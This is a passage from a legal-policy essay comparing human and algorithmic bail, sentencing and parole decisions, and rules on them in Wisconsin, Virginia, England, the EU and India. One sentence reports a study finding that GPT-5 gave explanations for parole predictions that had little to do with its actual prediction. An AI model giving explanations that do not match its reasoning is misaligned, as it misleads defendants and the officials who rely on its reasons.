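A more modest version is that the decision-maker shouldn't ignore relevant facts about the defendant. Solove and Matsumi argue that turning a life into data often removes the context that gives it meaning, and that facts that are easy to count then displace those that aren't. This is a good reason to have a person or a machine read the whole file, but it is also a claim about accuracy, at least when the question is what the defendant will do. A decision-maker who uses the missing facts will predict better if they are informative.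 If they aren't, it is hard to see how leaving them out of a forecast wrongs the defendant. The claim that machines can't take such facts into account is also weaker now that a language model can read the neighbour's statement and the messages.

People should have a fair chance to avoid punishment by choosing how to behave, so the state shouldn't hold things against them that they couldn't control. COMPAS risk assessments can include questions about whether a defendant's parents separated and whether his friends have been arrested. Even if the answers improve the forecast, a defendant can reasonably object to spending longer in prison because his parents separated. He has a weaker objection when a tool counts his missed court dates, since he could have gone to court.

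Applied consistently, this principle would exclude age, which nobody chooses and which is among the best predictors of reoffending. Some people might accept the loss of accuracy for sentencing, where the state is punishing someone, but not for deciding whether to send a text-message reminder. In either case, the principle restricts which facts may count, not whether a person or a formula makes the prediction. It allows a formula that uses only a man's own past conduct, but forbids a judge from giving him a longer sentence because he comes from a bad family.

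Sunstein's concern about noise is also about fairness, since it seems unfair for two similar defendants to get different results because they saw different judges. Solove and Matsumi reply that human inconsistency can reduce the harm of bias, because an algorithm repeats the same bias in every case. But inconsistency may not reduce the total harm. Suppose ten judges each hear 100 defendants from a minority group, and two of the judges are prejudiced and wrongly jail 30 each. A tool that wrongly jails six in every 100 would harm the same number of people, 60 out of 1,000. With the judges, a defendant has an 80% chance of avoiding a prejudiced one, but his overall chance of being wrongly jailed is still 6%. The tool's bias is probably easier to find and correct, because an auditor can test one formula instead of investigating ten judges, but without an audit that bias may last for years in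 every courtroom in the state.

The argument for individual judgement therefore matters most for predictive fact-finding, where the case depends on evidence specific to the defendant. For numerical prediction, it mainly supports limits on what goes into the formula. It also applies to evaluative judgement, because how much a person deserves to suffer depends on what they did and why, not on what other people did after release.

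### Reasons that a defendant can challenge

One argument for leaving the decision to a judge is that anyone the state locks up should be able to contest the grounds for it, and so needs to know what they are. A judge can give reasons and listen to a reply. Nobody can learn the grounds from a secret formula, and a language model may give an explanation that has little to do with its prediction, as Laqueur and Copus found with GPT-5 and parole transcripts.

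What a defendant needs depends on what he wants to contest. He may think a recorded fact is wrong, for example because a missed court date belongs to another man with the same name. He may accept that he missed the date but dispute what it shows, because he was in hospital that day. Or he may object to the tool's general rule, for example that it counts a missed date even if the prosecutor later dropped the case.

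For the first kind of challenge, a simple tool is often better than a judge. The nine items in the PSA and the points for each are public, so a lawyer can redo the sum in a few minutes, but can't check a judge's reasoning that way. A lawyer with access to a more complicated model could also rerun it with one fact changed, to see whether the client's age or address made the difference. This wouldn't work with a judge, who would remember the first hearing.

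A defendant who disputes what a fact shows, rather than the fact itself, needs somebody outside the formula who can hear his explanation. The PSA's rules, for example, don't let staff remove a missed court date because of a hospital visit. Most of the evidence in predictive fact-finding is open to the same kind of dispute. If a man sent the message "See you on Sunday" to arrange to hand over a child's coat, he must be able to say so, and whoever decides must be able to change the forecast in response.

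A bail hearing is a poor place to argue about the general rule, because few defence lawyers can test whether a formula predicts well, and different judges could reach different conclusions about the same formula. A specialist regulator with access to the data would probably do better. The defendant would still need to know what the regulator found when it tested the formula, and how to complain about a mistake in his own record.

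The best objection to this argument is that judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones, as a 1975 study of bail judges cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggests. If a judge decides on a hunch and gives a more respectable reason, a defendant who rebuts that reason has not rebutted the real basis for the decision.

This objection is strong if reasons are supposed to describe how the judge thought. But reasons also limit what a judge can do, even when they do not describe her thinking. Suppose a judge detains a man and gives as her only reason that he has nowhere to live. If his lawyer returns with a signed lease, she has to release him or find another reason that she is willing to defend in public. A higher court can hold her to what she wrote, even if she really jailed him because she disliked his manner.

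A court could give a forecast from an AI system the same effect by ordering that a detention lapse if its stated ground turns out to be false. The argument requires a stated ground, a chance to answer it and someone with the power to change the result, so it doesn't strictly require a human forecaster. Disclosing the formula and the data meets most of these requirements for numerical prediction, but they are harder to meet for predictive fact-finding without a hearing. Evaluative judgements need reasons too, because a defendant can dispute whether the harm a court fears is serious enough to justify jailing him.

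### Someone to answer for the decision

When a released man kills his partner, the public wants to know who released him. An innocent man who loses his job after a week in jail also wants to know who was responsible. A machine can't resign or apologise, and punishing it would be pointless. If someone must answer for a decision that takes away liberty, and only a person can, then a person must make that decision.

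Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson added a democratic version of this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argued that people who judge others should also be subject to judgement, so that a judge decides each case knowing that she could in principle be the defendant. A machine could never be in that position, however accurate it was.

Role-reversibility explains why rule by perfectly accurate robot judges might still seem like a bad form of government. It is less persuasive as a description of actual courts, since a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to be jailed because she can't raise $300 bail, though being able to imagine it may be enough. But the idea concerns deciding what to do to people. It doesn't obviously extend to estimating the chance that someone will miss a court date, any more than it would forbid a judge to accept a DNA test result.

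In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, of Green and Chen, made the most damaging objection to the argument about answerability. Governments often permit a risky algorithm on condition that a person supervises it, but Green argued that people are bad at this. According to Solove and Matsumi, who rely on his article, studies show that people defer too readily to automated systems, overlook their errors and make changes that reduce accuracy. People also give too much weight to the factors the algorithm emphasises, and may feel less responsible for the result. Research on bail and probation has likewise found that overrides often fail.

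Green thought policies requiring human supervision could do more harm than having no such safeguard. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the human supervisor. If something goes wrong, it can blame her for failing to notice, even though she had little chance to improve the decision she signed.

He also saw a conflict in these policies, which demand both the consistency of an algorithm and the flexibility of a person. An official who departs from the score whenever a case seems unusual brings back the variation that the tool was supposed to remove, but if she never departs from it, she isn't exercising any judgement. Policies rarely specify which she should do.

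Suppose a bail judge has three hours to handle 30 cases, or six minutes for each. Every file comes with a score and a recommendation, and she has to write an explanation only when she departs from the recommendation. If each explanation takes four extra minutes, she has time for a few, but disagreeing in half the cases would make her finish an hour late. She is legally responsible for all 30 decisions, yet the court has arranged her day so that accepting a recommendation is easier than thinking the case through. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release a defendant may also have protected judges from blame, so signing a decision might place even less responsibility on a judge than it appears to.

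Defenders of human decisions could reply that this is an argument for better conditions, such as more time, access to the evidence and no penalty for disagreeing. Experience in Allegheny County gives that reply some support, because child-welfare workers there caught many faulty scores when they could look up the underlying records. But better conditions cost money, and a statute that only requires a human decision-maker doesn't provide funding for them.

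People outside the courtroom can also be answerable for a tool's use, including those who chose it, set its threshold and decided whether to test it on local cases. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify an algorithm, and show that the planned human oversight works, before they adopt it. An official who signed that justification would be answerable for the specific claims in it. But she couldn't tell a particular defendant why he was in jail, so a court would still need someone to answer for individual cases.

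The accountability argument applies most widely of the four, because somebody should answer for a numerical forecast, a finding about a message and a choice of threshold. For the forecast, a named person need only be responsible for the tool and its errors. For disputed evidence and value choices, that person should also have considered the case herself, because otherwise she cannot explain the decision.

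### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Most legal rules on this subject take the approach that Green criticised. They allow the algorithm and require a human decision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The trial judge referred to his COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the formula was secret, that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that COMPAS should not have taken his sex into account.

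He lost on all three points. The court thought it was enough that he could see his own answers and the resulting score, and that other studies had tested the tool's accuracy. It accepted that treating men and women differently made the scores more accurate. On individual sentencing, it held that the score would be a problem if it were the deciding factor, but that here it only gave the judge "more complete information". Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities.

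This line rests on both principle and accuracy. The bar on determinative scores protects individual judgement, while the warnings address the chance that the scores are wrong. The warnings may have little effect. Solove and Matsumi report that Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave participants the same warnings in an experiment published in 2021 and found no significant effect on their decisions.

A general warning that a tool is doubtful also doesn't help a judge decide which scores to override, because it doesn't identify the wrong ones. If she is warned that the tool has never been tested on local cases, she has reason to trust every score a little less, including the correct ones.

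Virginia's 2025 law, as now in force, does not contain the phrase "sole basis", although it is widely described as banning AI recommendations from being the "sole basis" of a criminal justice decision. VPAP's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool for criminal justice purpose* (2025) describes the bill this way, but it summarises the version that the House first passed. The phrase does appear in an early text from the Virginia General Assembly. The governor proposed changes while the bill was before him, and legislators were accepting some of them, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

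In June 2026, the section of the Code of Virginia titled *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* required the judge or other responsible official to make all decisions on matters such as pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and forbade any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The Virginia General Assembly also made AI recommendations open to any challenge or objection that the law already permits, but this doesn't by itself give a defendant a new right to see the formula.

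The two versions could lead to different results. Suppose a parole official reads only a risk score and then signs a refusal. Under the earlier text, this looks unlawful, because the score was the sole basis for the decision. Under the enacted text, the official can say that she was involved and made the decision. A court might demand more than a signature, but the text doesn't clearly require it. However, the enacted text states more directly whose decision it is, so an agency could not lawfully let a computer issue the refusal.

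Cliff Hayes, the delegate who introduced the bill, gave both kinds of reason. He told WVTF that AI tools often have biases and lack transparency, and that human judgement "must remain central" in decisions about liberty. The enacted law follows the second reason. It has no accuracy requirement, so it gives a well-tested tool no more authority than a useless one.

England and Wales rely on guidance and on the ordinary duties of judges. The judiciary first published guidance for judges on using AI in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. Judges are personally responsible for material issued in their name. They may use AI for tasks such as summarising long documents, but the guidance recommends against using it for legal analysis. The guidance is mainly a response to chatbots that invent cases or leak confidential information, and it doesn't set rules for risk scores.

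Sentencing judges in England and Wales already see risk scores, because probation officers use statistical tools to prepare their reports. To impose certain long sentences, a judge must decide for herself whether the offender poses a significant risk of serious harm to the public. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Lang* (2005) that a risk assessment in a report guides her but doesn't bind her. The result is close to *Loomis*, although it comes from a general rule about expert reports that long predates concerns about AI judges.

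### Laws that ban the prediction itself

The European Union and India have gone further by trying to rule out some predictions altogether, even when a person makes the final decision.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover AI systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

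For example, a police force can't use AI to list the residents most likely to become burglars based on their age, debts and address. But it may use AI to help an officer assess whether a suspect was involved in a burglary if the victim has identified him and his phone was near the house. The law treats the two cases differently because the residents on the list have done nothing to attract suspicion. One of the Act's recitals links the ban to the presumption of innocence and requires that people be judged on their actual behaviour. Because the ban rests on this principle, a more accurate list would still be unlawful.

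The exception for verifiable facts covers assessments of whether someone was involved in a crime, not whether they will reoffend. Tools that predict reoffending still avoid the ban if they don't rely solely on profiling. The Act classes these tools as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them, so they are lawful but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. It is unclear how much else a tool needs besides profiling. A forecast based on a man's convictions uses verified facts about his conduct, but automatically processing those facts to predict his behaviour also fits the usual legal definition of profiling.

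The ban also covers only predictions of crime, so it does not apply to a tool that predicts only missed court dates where missing one is not a criminal offence. A simple table of points, like the PSA's, may not count as an AI system.

The Act is less strict about courts. It classes as high-risk the AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to those facts, as Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* also notes. Recital 61 states that such tools can support a judge's decision-making but should not replace it, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the law but are not themselves binding. The duties for high-risk systems also start later than the bans.

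India's proposal is the strictest. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India's AI committee published a draft of the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* for public comment. The draft would ban AI risk scoring "for any purpose in court processes", including flight risk, reoffending, bail and the credibility of witnesses, according to The Indian Express' *Supreme Court panel proposes complete ban on using AI to decide verdicts*. Its definition of risk scoring covers both numbers and categories, so replacing "30%" with "medium risk" would not avoid the ban. Another clause would more generally prohibit using AI to predict the future conduct of parties or witnesses. The regulations would not allow any authority to relax these prohibitions later, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts*.

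The rules are not in force. The committee extended the deadline for comments to 15 July, and Jagran, a Hindi news outlet, still described them as a draft in late November 2026. Even a final version would not apply everywhere at once, because the chief justice of each High Court would have to bring it into force for the courts below.

D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, supported the same line in a speech that month. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores* (2026), reports his five tests for any AI tool in a courtroom. Judges must keep control of decisions, and AI probability scores must play no part in matters of personal liberty. Courts must tell litigants when they use AI, make sure the technology reaches people without digital access, and keep sensitive data secure. He said a tool that failed any of these tests had no place in court. His remarks are a former judge's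 opinion and don't change the status of the draft.

Supporters of the ban appeal partly to accuracy. Mondaq's *Critical Analysis Of India's Draft Regulations For Use Of Artificial Intelligence* welcomes it because of the racial bias that researchers found in COMPAS. But different kinds of fairness conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates, whether a computer or a judge makes the forecasts. Forbes India supports the draft with the better argument that people accept decisions they see as fair, even when they lose, so a court needs legitimacy more than accuracy. If Indian defendants would see a computer score as an insult, that is a real drawback. Researchers could ask them whether they would mind it more than being jailed by a judge who predicted badly.

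The draft also makes a judicial officer who uses AI solely accountable for the decision. She can't excuse a plainly wrong decision by pointing to the machine's opacity or its made-up output. Yet the draft lets her skip checking an AI output if she records her reasons. Mondaq criticises the draft for doing too little about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. Making a judge accountable doesn't help her notice an error, and Green worried about this gap between responsibility and control.

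### Where the law is strictest

The table compares these rules as they stood in late November 2026.

| Rule | Status | May a judge use a statistical forecast as advice? | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *State v. Loomis* | In force in Wisconsin | Yes, with warnings, but not to determine the sentence | Both |
| Code of Virginia | In force | Yes | Principle |
| England and Wales | Guidance and case law | Yes | Principle |
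| EU AI Act | Ban in force | Usually, but not a forecast of crime based solely on profiling | Principle |
| Indian draft | Not in force | No, if AI produces it | Mostly principle |

None of these rules makes a tool's authority depend on how well it predicts. A rule based on accuracy might let a court rely on a tool for missed court dates once the tool had predicted them better than local judges, but forbid the same court to use a tool for threats to witnesses until someone had tested it. Neither Virginia's rule nor the Indian draft makes this distinction, and the Indian draft would ban both forecasts.

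India's draft nearly reverses the ranking of AI uses that accuracy would suggest. It would ban AI adjudication or sentencing without a human in the loop, and treat any AI output on those questions as advice for the judge to evaluate independently. An AI system could apparently advise on how many years a man deserves in prison, provided it did not predict his behaviour, even though a sentence is an evaluative judgement with no outcome to check it against. It could not advise on whether he will come to court next month, which is the question that comes closest to passing the tests for numerical prediction.

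This ordering can be defended. A judge may find it easier to resist an AI's opinion about what someone deserves than a precise-looking 37% chance that he will abscond. India may also lack tools tested on its own defendants, and a formula built for New York would deserve little trust in Delhi. But concern about untested tools supports a ban that ends once someone tests them, and the draft's ban would be permanent unless the regulations changed.

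Courts would still have to make predictions if the score were banned. An Indian judge deciding on bail has to consider whether the accused will flee, and under the draft she would do so without a formula. The defendant would still face a prediction based on other people's behaviour, but one that nobody had written down or tested.

The EU's ban has a stronger basis because the state often doesn't need to make the predictions that the ban forbids. A bail court must form some view about whether a defendant will return, but a police force can decline to guess which residents will become burglars. Concerns about accuracy mostly support the ban too, because such guesses would probably be poor. Serious crimes are rare, and most people listed as future offenders would never commit one.

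If the man in the invented bail hearing appeared before an Indian court under these rules, the judge could, with the necessary approval, use an AI tool to translate his messages and summarise the file. She could not ask it whether he was likely to miss court or whether the messages showed that he was a danger to his partner. She would have to make both predictions herself, although there is only weak evidence that people are better than AI at judging danger from such messages, and even weaker evidence that they are better at predicting missed court dates.
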